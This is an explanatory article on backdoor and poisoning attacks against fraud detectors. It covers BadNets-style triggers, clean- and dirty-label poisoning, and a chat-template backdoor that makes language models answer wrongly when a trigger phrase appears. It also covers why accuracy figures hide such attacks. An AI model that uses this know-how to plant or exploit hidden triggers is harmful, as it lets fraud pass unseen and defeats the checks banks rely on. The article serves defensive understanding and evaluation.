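# Backdoors in Fine-Tuned Fraud-Detection Models: How Poisoning Installs a Trigger and Why Testing Misses It

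## Fraud detectors, fine-tuning and the measurement of accuracy

A fraud detector is a program that estimates how likely a payment, an account or an insurance claim is to be fraudulent. Banks and payment companies run these programs continuously on transactions, and many now use machine learning, in which engineers fit a model to past cases with known outcomes instead of writing rules that describe fraud. Increasingly, engineers start with a model that somebody else has already trained. An attacker who can alter the training examples or the model's stored parameters may be able to plant a backdoor, a response that stays hidden until an input contains a signal the attacker chose. How much harm a backdoor does depends a good deal on practical details such as who labels the examples and which numbers a bank checks before releasing the model.

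### From a payment to an alert

The trained model is one layer among several. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, described a system based on the one their industrial partner ran. The card terminal first checks the PIN, the balance and the status of the card. Hand-written rules then block payments that look plainly fraudulent. Payments that pass both checks go through. A second set of hand-written rules and the trained model then each score the payment, and human investigators examine the payments with the highest scores. In some recent systems, according to the chapter *Credit card fraud detection system* in the Fraud Detection Handbook, a free online textbook, a very high score bypasses the investigators and triggers a text message asking the cardholder whether the payment is theirs.

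A payment request contains few fields: merchant, cardholder, amount, date and time. A 400-euro purchase means little by itself, so the software adds aggregated features, such as the customer's average weekly spending, the number of payments that day and the location of recent purchases. The model receives all of this as one row of values. Other tools in fraud departments work on text. In *FIA Framework*, Shuster, Zloof and colleagues (2025) used large language models to build an assistant that handles parts of card-fraud alert investigations and drafts the explanatory report.

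The detector outputs a score, usually between 0 and 1, where higher means more suspicious. Someone has to choose a threshold, and the system treats every payment above it as fraud. That choice often depends on staffing, because investigators can check only a few alerts a day. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore define the alerts as the *k* riskiest payments of the day, where *k* is the number the staff can handle. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the payments company Ant International where the limit is 0.5% of transactions and the whole path from payment to decision has to finish within 250 milliseconds.

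### Where the labels come from

To learn, a model needs past payments labelled as genuine or fraudulent, and these labels arrive slowly. Investigators are the quickest source. They call the cardholder about an alert, label the payment, and typically check the card's other recent payments too.

Cardholders supply more labels when they dispute a payment. In online retail a common label is the chargeback, in which the bank that issued the card refunds the cardholder. These labels arrive late because people need time to notice the misuse and file a dispute, as *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) explains. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) puts the lag at nearly a month, and adds that some cardholders never notice the fraud and some chargebacks have nothing to do with fraud. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) gives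 a longer lag, weeks to months, for labels that depend on an investigation, and these stay incomplete because investigators can cover only some cases.

In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, a payment that nobody has disputed after a set period, such as a month, is labelled genuine by default and added to the training data. The great majority of training examples are labelled this way. A fraud that both the bank and the customer missed is therefore used to train the model as an example of legitimate behaviour. The bank also does not fully control its labels, because customers, including dishonest ones, influence them by choosing which payments to dispute.

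### Trees, neural networks and language models

A decision tree sorts a payment through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the amount is above 900 euros or the merchant is abroad, and gives a score at the end of each path. A single tree is crude, so practitioners combine many into an ensemble. In gradient boosting, a popular way to do this, the training program adds small trees one at a time and fits each to the errors that remain after the earlier trees.

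A neural network for tables passes the same fields through layers of adjustable numbers called weights. Newer ones use the transformer, the design behind chatbots, and treat either the fields of one payment or a customer's past payments as items in a sequence. Mastercard is training such a network on billions of anonymised transactions and calls it a large tabular model to distinguish it from a large language model.

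A language model, by contrast, reads the transaction as text. *Reinforcement Learning of Large Language Models for Interpretable Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2026) gave small language models extra training on records from a Chinese payment company, including shipping details, product descriptions and order history, which substantially improved their results on data kept out of training. Without extra training or other help, language models do badly at this task. In *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs* (2025), models that received only the transaction itself did much worse than strong tabular methods, and one model, Qwen3-14B, did no better than guessing on one dataset. Adding similar past cases to the prompt improved the results.

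The weakness has a structural cause. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a transformer that the digital bank Revolut trained on customer histories, points out that writing a record as text makes it much longer, because every field name is split into several pieces. Numbers are split into fragments of digits, which loses their size and order. Revolut's model instead sorts each amount into a percentile band and gives each band its own symbol.

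Most of the European banks for which there is evidence use the older techniques. Between May and August 2025, the European Central Bank (ECB) held workshops with 13 banks chosen from those that reported using AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. Ten used it to detect fraud. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025), a newsletter article on the workshops, reports that the banks mainly used tree-based models for both purposes and used neural networks mainly for fraud detection. The annex, *AI workshops with banks 2025* (ECB, 2025), gives gradient boosting as the typical example of a tree-based model and states that no participating bank had adopted generative AI, the type used in chatbots, for fraud detection.

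Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from so small a sample. The ten banks make up about 26% of the large supervised banks that report using AI against fraud. Some big firms have also adopted newer models since. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Builds One AI Model to Catch 85% More Fraud* (2026), a trade-press report, describes a single model that the bank trained on card payments and two kinds of bank transfer. It reports that the model improved card-fraud detection by up to 85.5% over the bank's task-specific models. Han and colleagues compared three systems on Ant International's live traffic, measuring the share of risky payments that each system placed in its top 0.5% of scores. Gradient-boosted trees reached 7.39%, an earlier neural network for tables 16.52%, and the new 7-billion-parameter payment model 29.79%.

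These newer systems learn from payment records rather than general text, which limits how far findings about poisoned language models carry over. The findings apply directly to tools that handle alerts or claims as text, and to language-model detectors, which are still mostly a research subject. They are suggestive for payment transformers, which have a similar architecture and two-step training but different inputs. The lessons about altered base models hardly apply to gradient-boosted trees, since a bank normally fits the trees to its own records instead of starting from someone else's weights. Poisoned training data remains a concern for all of these systems.

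### Base models, fine-tuning and adapters

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model, called the base model, on a smaller, task-specific dataset. The base model has already had a long first round of training that needs no fraud labels. For PRAGMA, Revolut used 24 billion events from 26 million user records in this first round. The training program hid some of the fields and adjusted the weights until the model could fill in the missing values well. Fine-tuning starts from those weights. The engineers feed in labelled cases, compare each score with the label and adjust the weights to reduce the error.

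Fine-tuning is attractive because it can work with few labels. Han and colleagues tested their model on AlipayHK, a Hong Kong business with only 732 fraud-type examples in its training data. With a tenth of the labels, the fine-tuned model placed 27.75% of risky payments in the top 0.5% of scores. The same architecture without the first round of training placed 10.41% there with all of the labels. If the tenth was a proportional sample, roughly 73 examples of fraud were enough to fine-tune the better detector.

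Updating every weight is costly, though, and leaves the owner with a full-size copy of the model for each task. An adapter avoids this. The engineers freeze most or all of the base model and train a small set of added parameters, which they can store and share as a separate file. Revolut uses a common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Take a frozen table of weights *W* with *d* rows and *d* columns. LoRA adds a correction made from two thin tables, *B* (*d* × *r*) and *A* (*r* × *d*):

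*W′* = *W* + (*α*/*r*) · *BA*

Here *r* is a small number and *α* sets the strength of the correction. Ostroukhov and colleagues set both to 8 by default. In their 100-million-parameter model *d* is 512, so adapting a square table of 262,144 weights takes only 8,192 new ones, about 3%. For whole models, they put the share at 2–4%. On fraud detection, the adapted model beat the same architecture trained from scratch by 8% in precision (the share of its alerts that were right) and 17% in recall (the share of frauds it caught). Both gains are relative because Revolut keeps the absolute figures secret.

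The base model, fine-tuning data and training computers can come from different sources. The U.S. Treasury's *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* (2024), which drew on 42 interviews from late 2023, describes several arrangements. The largest banks and many midsize institutions combined models built on their own data with commercial models fine-tuned on that data. Some institutions sent sample or anonymised data to an outside company that developed the model for them. Many bought at least some of their fraud or security tools from vendors that relied on other vendors. Small institutions depend most on suppliers because they have less fraud history to learn from.

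Of the ten banks in the ECB sample with fraud models, seven had developed them in-house and two used them through a partnership. The term "in-house" is loose, because banks in the sample often drew on external risk engines, data or open-source libraries, and cloud companies often hosted the result. Revolut trained its own base model but also tried a version in which a ready-made language model, Nemotron-1B-v2, handled the text fields with its weights frozen. Fraud precision rose by 3.8% and recall fell by 0.7%. Revolut keeps that version as an option, not the default, but it shows how outside weights can end up inside a bank's own detector. In-house development may be becoming more common. PYMNTS found that the share of financial institutions intending to develop their next fraud systems in-house rose from 44% to 71% within a year.

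### Accuracy, recall and the base rate

Once the threshold is fixed, every decision falls into one of four boxes, and the table that counts them is the confusion matrix. A true positive (TP) is a fraud that the model flags, and a false negative (FN) is a fraud that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a genuine payment that it flags by mistake, and a true negative (TN) is a genuine payment that it lets through. With *N* for the total, the usual measures follow:

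- accuracy = (TP + TN) / *N*, the share of all decisions that are right
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of frauds that the model catches
- false-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of genuine payments that it flags
- base rate = (TP + FN) / *N*, the share of all cases that are fraudulent

Accuracy is misleading for fraud detectors mainly because the base rate, the share of payments that are fraudulent, is so low. In real card data it is typically well under 1%, according to the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Machine learning for credit card fraud detection*. The standard public example is a set of European card payments from two days in September 2013, which Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015) released. It contains 492 frauds among 284,807 transactions, a base rate of 0.17%. A detector that never reports fraud would classify all 284,315 genuine payments correctly and miss all 492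 frauds, for an accuracy of 99.83%. The table compares it with a hypothetical useful detector.

| | Never reports fraud | Invented working detector |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught (TP) | 0 | 400 |
| Frauds missed (FN) | 492 | 92 |
| False alarms (FP) | 0 | 1,000 |
| Genuine payments let through (TN) | 284,315 | 283,315 |
| Accuracy | 99.83% | 99.62% |
| Recall | 0% | 81.3% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 0.35% |

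The useless program wins on accuracy. The reason is plain if one writes accuracy in terms of the other measures, with *b* for the base rate:

accuracy = *b* × recall + (1 − *b*) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

Recall has a weight of only 0.17% in the accuracy score here, so a model could go from catching every fraud to catching none and lose less than 0.2 percentage points of accuracy.

Accuracy has a second defect, even when fraud is common. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Threshold-based metrics* gives an example of ten payments, two of them fraudulent. With the threshold at its maximum, the detector flags nothing and is right 80% of the time. With the threshold at 0.3, it catches both frauds but raises two false alarms, so its accuracy is the same. Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, but a missed fraud usually costs a bank much more than a phone call to an honest customer. Fraud teams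 therefore tend to look at recall and precision together, or at recall within a fixed budget of alerts.

### The usual release test

Before training, the engineers set aside some labelled payments as a test set. They fit several candidate models to the rest, score them on the test set and keep the best. They must split the data carefully because payments are ordered in time and the labels of recent ones are still incomplete. A common solution is to train on earlier months and test on later ones.

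A model that does well offline is then tried on live traffic, and Han and colleagues describe one such trial in unusual detail. From June 8 to August 2, 2026, the new model and its two predecessors scored randomly assigned payments without intervening, while the company waited to see which payments turned out to be bad. From August 3 to October 14, each model made real decisions under the same rules and the same 0.5% budget. The measure was now the value of chargebacks as a share of the value of successful payments. This share was 28.28% lower for the new model than for the gradient-boosted trees, or 26.09% lower after correcting for differences in transaction dates. The financial records stop on October 25, which left only eleven days for the last payments to be disputed. The absolute rates are therefore probably too low for all three models, though this should affect the comparison less.

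The ECB found banks that monitor models after release through central dashboards, which track standard performance indicators, and regular expert reviews of whether the results look plausible. None of the 13 banks let a model keep learning by itself once in use, so its behaviour changes only when staff retrain or replace it. Few had automated validation tools or an explicit fallback procedure in case the AI failed.

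## What a backdoor is and what it is not

A backdoored model treats ordinary payments normally and gives the attacker's answer only when an input carries the trigger. Some researchers call such a model trojaned. Tests on past payments and performance dashboards show a bank how its detector treats ordinary payments, so they can miss a backdoor.

### The stop sign and the sticker

NIST (2025), the U.S. standards agency, dates the first poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and the first backdoor attack to 2017, when Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg published *BadNets*. The paper describes a hypothetical user who pays an outside company to train a model and accepts it if it is accurate enough on a held-out test set. A dishonest trainer wants the model to pass that check but answer differently from an honestly trained one whenever an input has a property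 the trainer secretly chose.

The best-known BadNets experiment used 8,612 images of U.S. stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The researchers copied some of the stop-sign images, added a picture the size of a Post-it note (a yellow square, a bomb or a flower) and labelled the copies as speed-limit signs. They then trained a separate network for each picture on the original images and the altered copies. A network trained without the altered copies averaged 90.0% accuracy on clean images. The three poisoned networks averaged 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, but each classified more than 90% of the stop signs with the added picture as speed-limit signs. The researchers also put a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and a poisoned network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

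In another version, the sticker made the network assign any sign to a randomly chosen wrong class. That network scored 86.4% on clean images and 1.3% on images with the sticker. The sticker also lowered the unpoisoned network's accuracy, from 90.0% to 82.0%, so the 1.3% should be compared with 82.0%. Part of a sticker's effect remained after the researchers retrained a poisoned network on Swedish signs.

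### The definition and its measures

Let *f* be the model, *x* an input and *y* the correct answer. Let *t* be the trigger and *g* a function that adds it, so that *g*(*x*, *t*) is the triggered version of *x*. Let *y*\* be the target label. A backdoored model meets two conditions:

- *f*(*x*) = *y* on ordinary inputs, about as often as for an honestly trained model
- *f*(*g*(*x*, *t*)) = *y*\* on triggered inputs, whatever the correct answer

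Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, use this notation for language models, where *y*\* can be a whole response. For a fraud detector, *x* might be a false insurance claim, *t* a phrase, *g* the act of typing that phrase into the claim, and *y*\* the label "legitimate". In practice neither condition holds perfectly, so researchers measure how nearly a model meets them:

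- clean accuracy = the share of test inputs for which *f*(*x*) = *y*
- triggered accuracy = the share of test inputs for which *f*(*g*(*x*, *t*)) = *y*
- attack success rate = among test inputs with *y* ≠ *y*\*, the share for which *f*(*g*(*x*, *t*)) = *y*\*

The restriction in the last line comes from *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025). Other definitions, such as those in *SoK* (2025) and *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), count all triggered inputs. That may do little harm with ten evenly sized classes, but it makes the measure useless for fraud. The invented working detector, which catches 81.3% of frauds, labels 99.5% of all payments legitimate, so a trigger with no effect would have a 99.5% success rate under the looser definition. The restricted definition gives 18.7%, the share of frauds that the detector misses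 without a trigger. An attack success rate for a fraud detector should therefore be reported with that miss rate.

Triggered accuracy has the same weakness. Let *b* be the share of frauds among the triggered test inputs, *s* the attack success rate and *h* the share of triggered genuine payments that the model still calls genuine. With "legitimate" as the target label,

triggered accuracy = *b*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *b*)*h*

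If every test input is a fraud, triggered accuracy is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share of triggered frauds that the model labels legitimate. If 0.17% of the inputs are frauds, as in the European card data, a perfect backdoor makes the model label every triggered input legitimate and leaves triggered accuracy at 99.83%.

The two conditions together make the attack covert. Suppose a share *q* of the inputs in an ordinary test set happen to contain the trigger. Then

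measured accuracy = (1 − *q*) × clean accuracy + *q* × triggered accuracy

The first condition keeps clean accuracy close to that of a model without a backdoor, and a rare trigger keeps *q* close to zero. If one input in 10,000 contains the trigger, a fall in triggered accuracy from 100% to 0% lowers measured accuracy by 0.01 percentage points.

Neither condition is enough alone. Every working model without a backdoor meets the first, and a model that labels everything legitimate meets the second for any trigger. When fraud is rare, this second model also has high accuracy on clean inputs, so the first condition must cover recall on those inputs too.

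### Kinds of trigger

In text, the simplest trigger is a rare string. The usual example is "cf", which hardly anyone types by accident; it appears in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2024) by Zhao, Jia and colleagues. A trigger can also be an ordinary phrase, such as "I watched this movie" in a film review. The testers in TrojAI, a U.S. intelligence research programme on backdoors, tried both kinds. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, explains that common phrases are harder to notice than random words but less specific, because they also turn up in text from people who know nothing of the backdoor.

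A trigger can be the style or syntax of a text, which a search for suspicious words would not find. Kirci and Gursoy tested attacks that rewrite the whole text in a Biblical style or fit it to a fixed sentence structure.

For a detector that reads rows of values, the trigger is a value in one field or a combination of values across several. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) defines backdoor attacks as those in which the adversary can change one or a few features of an input. A fraudster can choose the amount, merchant and time of a payment, but can influence the aggregated features only indirectly. Malware detection provides good evidence that such triggers can work outside images and text. NIST describes an attack that planted small triggers in several kinds of malware classifier, including gradient-boosted trees and random forests.

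Word combinations are attractive triggers for an attacker because they rarely occur by chance. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) measured this on three language models with 5,000 ordinary queries. Single-word triggers set off the backdoor by accident on 0.8% to 1.2% of the queries, compared with 0.2% to 0.3% for two-word combinations. The combinations also worked more reliably when the attacker used them.

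A trigger can be a rare combination of normal parts. In one TrojAI exercise, the testers trained software agents to move across a grid while avoiding squares of lava, and used five lava squares in the shape of a cross as the trigger. The grid's random layout could produce that cross by chance, but seldom did. In payments, the combination of a common amount, a common merchant and a common hour might be just as rare.

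A trigger can also be static, meaning it is the same in every input, or dynamic, meaning it varies with the input. A global trigger makes the model assign the target label to inputs of any class, while a class-conditional trigger works only on a class the attacker has chosen. This second distinction matters less for a detector with only two labels. If the target label is "legitimate", the trigger is useful only on fraudulent inputs, so making it class-conditional helps only if the attacker wants to let through one kind of fraud and not others.

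### Wrong and correct labels

In wrong-label (dirty-label) poisoning, the attacker takes a training example from outside the target class, adds the trigger and changes the label to the target. The stickered stop signs are an example. In correct-label (clean-label) poisoning, the example already belongs to the target class, so the attacker adds only the trigger. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto training pictures of cats, and the label "cat" remained correct. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else.

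Correct-label poisoning is harder to spot than poisoning with wrong labels, because an inspector will suspect a hateful message labelled "no hate speech" but not a harmless message with that label. It is also harder to carry out. Kirci and Gursoy explain that the rest of the text already accounts for the label, so training does little to make the model rely on the trigger.

Both definitions assume that somebody assigns labels and that the attacker either can or cannot change them. This distinction is less clear in card fraud, because undisputed payments can be labelled genuine by default. Any cardholder can then create a correct-label example by making a real purchase that carries the trigger. If a fraudulent payment carries the trigger and goes undisputed, it becomes a wrong-label example even though nobody has altered the bank's records.

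### Neighbouring attacks and failures

Several other problems also make a fraud detector give wrong answers. They differ in what the attacker changes and in which inputs suffer.

| | Training data or weights altered | Input altered at the time of use | Inputs that go wrong | Shows in an ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Yes | Usually, to add the trigger | Those with the trigger | Rarely |
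| Label flipping to lower accuracy | Yes | No | All kinds | Usually |
| Poisoning aimed at one record | Yes | No | The chosen record | Rarely |
| Evasion | No | Yes | Those the attacker crafts | No |
| Data drift | No | No | Payments unlike the old ones | Only if the test data are recent |

Label flipping can serve several ends. NIST describes it as a simple way to degrade a whole model, though this may require tampering with a large share of the training data, and as an effective way to get a few chosen records misjudged. Wrong-label backdoor poisoning also flips labels, but it ties the flips to a trigger, so the model can learn the exception without getting worse at everything else. Damage to the whole model usually shows up in precision, recall and the other standard measures. Gu and colleagues likewise note that a validation set would have revealed an earlier attack on a jointly trained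 model, in which 10% poisoned data made the model misclassify a target class 99% of the time.

Poisoning aimed at one record can be as hard to detect as a backdoor. The attacker might pick one future claim and manipulate the training data so that the model accepts it. The attack has no use after that claim goes through, whereas a backdoor's owner can keep adding the trigger to new fraudulent claims. The boundary is partly a matter of convention. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) classifies backdoors as a conditional special case of targeted poisoning. NIST treats them as separate because only backdoor attacks require control of both the training and test data.

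An evasion attack does not change the model. The attacker searches for an input that an honestly trained model happens to misjudge, which Gu and colleagues compare to finding a bug. From outside, the result can look exactly like a backdoor trigger. In *Hidden Risks of Jev*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a commercial model that answers fixed-choice questions for other software, such as whether to approve a bank transfer. Without access to the model's training, they optimised a single piece of text to push it towards a chosen answer when appended to many different inputs. In a separate experiment, they planted a real backdoor in NanoJev, an independent open model, by corrupting 5% of its training records.

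A backdoor attacker first chooses the trigger and then makes the model respond to it, while an evader has to find an input that the model already misclassifies. Making a model harder to evade would therefore not remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues note that recognising a particular property of an input and treating it specially is part of what a neural network normally does.

Data drift makes a fraud detector less accurate without anyone tampering with the model. Customers change their habits and fraudsters invent new schemes, so a detector trained on last year's payments makes more errors. No single word or value switches these errors on and off. The usual remedy is retraining on recent data, which gives attackers an opportunity to poison the model. NIST gives the example of attack detectors in industrial plants, which operators retrain as sensor readings drift. An attacker who imitates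 faulty sensors during retraining can teach the detector to ignore a later attack.

### Cases at the edge

A model might clear every alert that concerns one named customer. The name is already in the input, so the customer doesn't have to add anything, and the case fits poorly with NIST's requirement that the attacker control the test data. It does fit the definition in *BadNets*, which requires only that an input have the chosen property. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) also allows triggers that occur in unmodified inputs, and gives a film director's name as an example.

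One can test whether a customer's name is the trigger by writing it into other people's fraudulent records. If the model clears those too, the name is the trigger. If it clears only the customer's own records, the behaviour is better described as the result of poisoning aimed at particular records. But a bank may also exempt a customer on purpose, such as an account that its own staff use for testing. The model then behaves just as it would with a backdoor, and somebody intended the behaviour in both cases. The difference is whether the people responsible for the model know about the exemption. If they do not, it is a backdoor.

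An accidental shortcut is harder to classify, and researchers disagree about whether it counts as a backdoor. If one merchant had no recorded fraud during the training period, the model may learn to treat its payments as safe, and a fraudster who notices can exploit this like a planted trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues found such a case in ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, where adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a model label it "tennis ball" although nobody had altered the data. They argue that most definitions would count this as a backdoor attack, and that without assumptions about the data no method can tell a trigger from a natural feature. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that normally trained models, including a language model, contain natural counterparts to most kinds of planted backdoor.

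Conditional behaviour does not distinguish the two kinds of model, because both have it. Secrecy looks like a better test, but only for some backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) contrasts its own backdoors, which require a secret key, with natural weaknesses, which anyone might exploit. Most triggers require no such key, and anyone who learned of the yellow Post-it could use it.

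The remaining difference is intent. If a backdoor has to be planted, the merchant shortcut is not one, even if a thief can use it. The distinction hardly changes the bank's losses, but it does change what the bank should do next. The bank needs better data in either case, but if the trigger was planted, it also needs to find out who had access.

Finally, a trigger might make the model label every payment that carries it as fraud. This is an ordinary backdoor with the target label reversed, and its success rate is the false-alarm rate on genuine payments that carry the trigger. If the model labels every payment as fraud with or without the trigger, it fails the first condition, and any release test would catch it. Whether this case counts as a backdoor depends on whether the behaviour is conditional on the trigger, regardless of the attacker's motive.

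A reversed backdoor, in which the trigger raises a purchase's fraud score, can also help a thief because investigators can check only so many alerts. If they can check 100 a day and 100 triggered purchases get the highest scores, they won't reach that day's real frauds, even if the model misjudged none of them.

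## What a fall in accuracy from 90% to 15% means

A fine-tuned fraud detector reportedly fell from 90% accuracy to 15% when its inputs contained a trigger. This claim has no traceable primary study behind it, so the figures are unverified. They are still worth analysing because a model with two labels can score 15% in several ways that would mean very different things for a bank.

### The same numbers in a study of chatbots

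*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) also reports a fall from 90% to 15%, but in the average factual accuracy of 18 openly available language models. The researchers left the training data and weights unchanged and altered the chat template, a small program that comes in the same file as the model and puts each conversation into the model's input format. Whenever a user's message contained the phrase "please answer precisely", the altered template added a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers.

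The questions came from SQuAD, a public question-answering dataset. One asked what Nikola Tesla's father had originally planned for him. A model using the original template correctly answered that he was to enter the priesthood, but with the altered template and the trigger, it answered that he was to become a doctor. Mean accuracy fell from 89.6% with the original template to 14.8% with the altered template and the trigger. Under the trigger, the Qwen models averaged 25.3%, while Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.2%.

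A bank could face this attack if it downloaded a language model to read alerts or claims. Gradient-boosted trees aren't vulnerable to it because they have no chat template to alter. Unlike poisoned weights, an altered template can be repaired without retraining the model. Fogel (2026), in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, advises companies to compare the template in a downloaded file with the model provider's original.

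The claim that these numbers describe a fraud detector may have started with a misreading of AI CERTs' *Cybersecurity Research Finds Stealth LLM Supply Chain Backdoors*, an undated article that promotes a security certification. It lists the fall from 90% to 15% close to a success rate of about 85% for a data-poisoning attack. The two results come from separate experiments, but a hurried reader could combine them, because an attack that succeeds in 85% of cases may leave 15% of the answers right. This is a guess, since the article doesn't mention fraud and there is no direct evidence that the claim began this way.

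The chatbot result is weak evidence about fraud detection. The question about Tesla's father has one right answer and countless wrong ones, so almost any disturbance lowers the score. A fraud detector, however, chooses between two labels. If a trigger made it guess at random, it would still be right about half the time, whatever the mix of fraudulent and legitimate payments. To score 15% on all but a very small test, the model has to strongly favour one label or swap the two.

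### The arithmetic

As before, *b* is the share of frauds among the triggered test payments, *s* the attack success rate with "legitimate" as the target label, and *h* the share of triggered genuine payments that the model still lets through. Adding the frauds that it still flags to the genuine payments that it lets through gives the formula from the previous section:

triggered accuracy = *b*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *b*)*h*

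A trigger that pushes payments towards "legitimate" should not cause new false alarms, so *h* will be close to 1. Setting it to exactly 1 leaves

triggered accuracy = 1 − *bs*

Since *s* cannot exceed 1, accuracy cannot fall below 1 − *b*. A score of 15% requires *bs* = 0.85, so at least 85% of the test payments must be frauds, and at exactly 85% the trigger has to work every time. A few false alarms lower this minimum only slightly, to 84.2% if the model wrongly flags 5% of the genuine payments.

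Most of a bank's payments are legitimate, so a trigger that only made the model clear frauds could not lower accuracy to 15% on ordinary payments. Either the test set was mostly frauds, or the trigger did something other than clear them.

### A trigger that clears frauds

Suppose the test set contains 1,000 frauds and no genuine payments, so accuracy equals recall. The model catches 900 of the frauds without the trigger and 150 with it. The attack success rate is 85%, compared with the 10% of frauds that the model misses without the trigger. The trigger lets through at least 750 frauds that the model would otherwise have caught.

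A thief who knows the trigger can get 85 of every 100 frauds past the bank's model instead of 10. If the frauds are of equal value and nothing else stops them, the thief steals 8.5 times as much. The bank's hand-written rules may still block some of these payments, and cardholders will dispute others, though usually after the money has gone. The model still catches frauds without the trigger as often as before. The trigger doesn't cause the model to refuse honest customers' purchases, so the bank gets no complaints about refusals that could alert it to the problem.

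If the claim comes from a real experiment, the experiment probably tested only frauds containing the trigger. Measuring attack success requires no other cases, so someone could easily have described the fall in recall as a fall in accuracy.

However, both figures would have to come from the same frauds. The invented working detector from the first section is right on 99.62% of the European card payments but catches only 81.3% of the frauds among them. Comparing these two percentages would show a fall of 18 percentage points even without a trigger.

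### A trigger that flags everything

Suppose the test set has 150 frauds and 850 genuine payments. Without the trigger, the model catches 120 of the frauds and lets through 780 of the genuine payments, which gives an accuracy of 90%. With the trigger, it flags every payment. It is then right only about the 150 frauds, so accuracy falls to 15%, while recall rises from 80% to 100%.

In the formula, *s* and *h* are both zero, so accuracy equals *b*. The attacker's target label is "fraud", and the model flags every triggered fraud.

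The harm depends on what the bank does with flagged payments. If it blocks them all, it would refuse 850 genuine purchases in this example and would probably learn of the problem the same day. If investigators check only the riskiest payments, most flags go unchecked, but false flags can still take the place of real frauds among the payments they check.

Poisoning might not have caused this fall in accuracy. The trigger could be a value that never occurred in training, such as an unused merchant code, and an unpoisoned model might also flag every payment that contained it. One would have to test an unpoisoned model on the same payments to find out.

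### A trigger that reverses the labels

A trigger could also make the model call frauds legitimate and genuine payments fraudulent. With 500 of each, suppose the model correctly classifies 450 of each without the trigger and 75 of each with it. Accuracy again falls from 90% to 15%. Here *s* is 0.85 and *h* is 0.15, so the model is right on 15% of each class, and its accuracy is 15% whatever the mix of payments. If the trigger reversed every answer, accuracy would fall from 90% to 10%.

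The model would let through most frauds that carried the trigger and flag most honest purchases that happened to carry it. A thief gains nothing from these false alarms and risks discovery because of them, so reversing the model's answers would suit a saboteur better. If no honest customer ever produces the trigger, though, the bank's live payments would look the same as under a trigger that only clears frauds.

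This is the closest counterpart to the chatbot experiment, in which the hidden instruction asked for wrong answers to every question. A model that is wrong this reliably can still tell fraudulent payments from legitimate ones. On the balanced test set, anyone who knew the trigger could swap the two labels and be right 85% of the time. If a trigger makes the model give every payment the same label, swapping the labels does not produce a working detector.

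Detectors built on language models can also fail by returning text that is neither label. If the scoring program counts a refusal or an unfinished answer as an error, a trigger that only disrupts the output can bring accuracy down to 15%, whatever the mix of fraudulent and legitimate payments. Something similar happened when Fogel and colleagues tested their attack on software agents. Qwen3-8B sometimes reached its output limit before it finished reasoning, which partly explains why the attack succeeded less often on it than on the other two models.

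### How the test set changes the result

The table compares the three triggers on different mixes of payments. It assumes that each trigger works perfectly and that, without a trigger, the detector catches 90% of frauds and lets through 90% of genuine payments, so its accuracy is 90% on every mix.

| Frauds in the test set | Clears every fraud | Flags everything | Reverses every label |
|---|---|---|---|
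| 100% | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| 85% | 15% | 85% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 15% | 85% | 15% | 10% |
| 0.17% | 99.83% | 0.17% | 10% |

A score of 15% appears twice, for attacks with opposite aims. On a balanced test set, where half the payments are fraudulent, a trigger that makes the model label every fraudulent payment genuine lowers accuracy only to 50%, because the model is still right about all the genuine payments. If accuracy on such a set falls to 15%, the trigger must come closer to swapping the two labels, or the model must often give no usable answer.

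In the last row, accuracy rises when the trigger makes the detector pass every fraud. Most of the rise occurs because the trigger also removes the assumed detector's unrealistically large number of false alarms. The invented working detector's accuracy rises only from 99.62% to 99.83%, the same as that of the program that never reports fraud. At a natural base rate, a trigger that hides every fraud can therefore look like a slight improvement in the model.

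### What a report has to give

Studies of backdoors usually rely on more than a single accuracy figure. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) studies a small language model that a trigger phrase causes to agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggests. It reports an attack success rate, which is near 100% for a working backdoor, and clean accuracy, which stays at about 88%. Those two measures are enough for a question-answering model, but clean accuracy shows too little about how well a fraud detector catches fraud, so a report on a fraud detector should give recall and the false-alarm rate instead of clean accuracy.

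Fogel and colleagues used a good design for separating the effects of the template and the trigger phrase. They tested each model with the original and altered templates, with and without the phrase, using 500 questions for each of the four combinations. This shows whether the phrase does any damage by itself and whether the altered template changes the model's behavior without the phrase. With only the altered template or only the phrase, accuracy differed from the baseline by an average of 1.7 percentage points.

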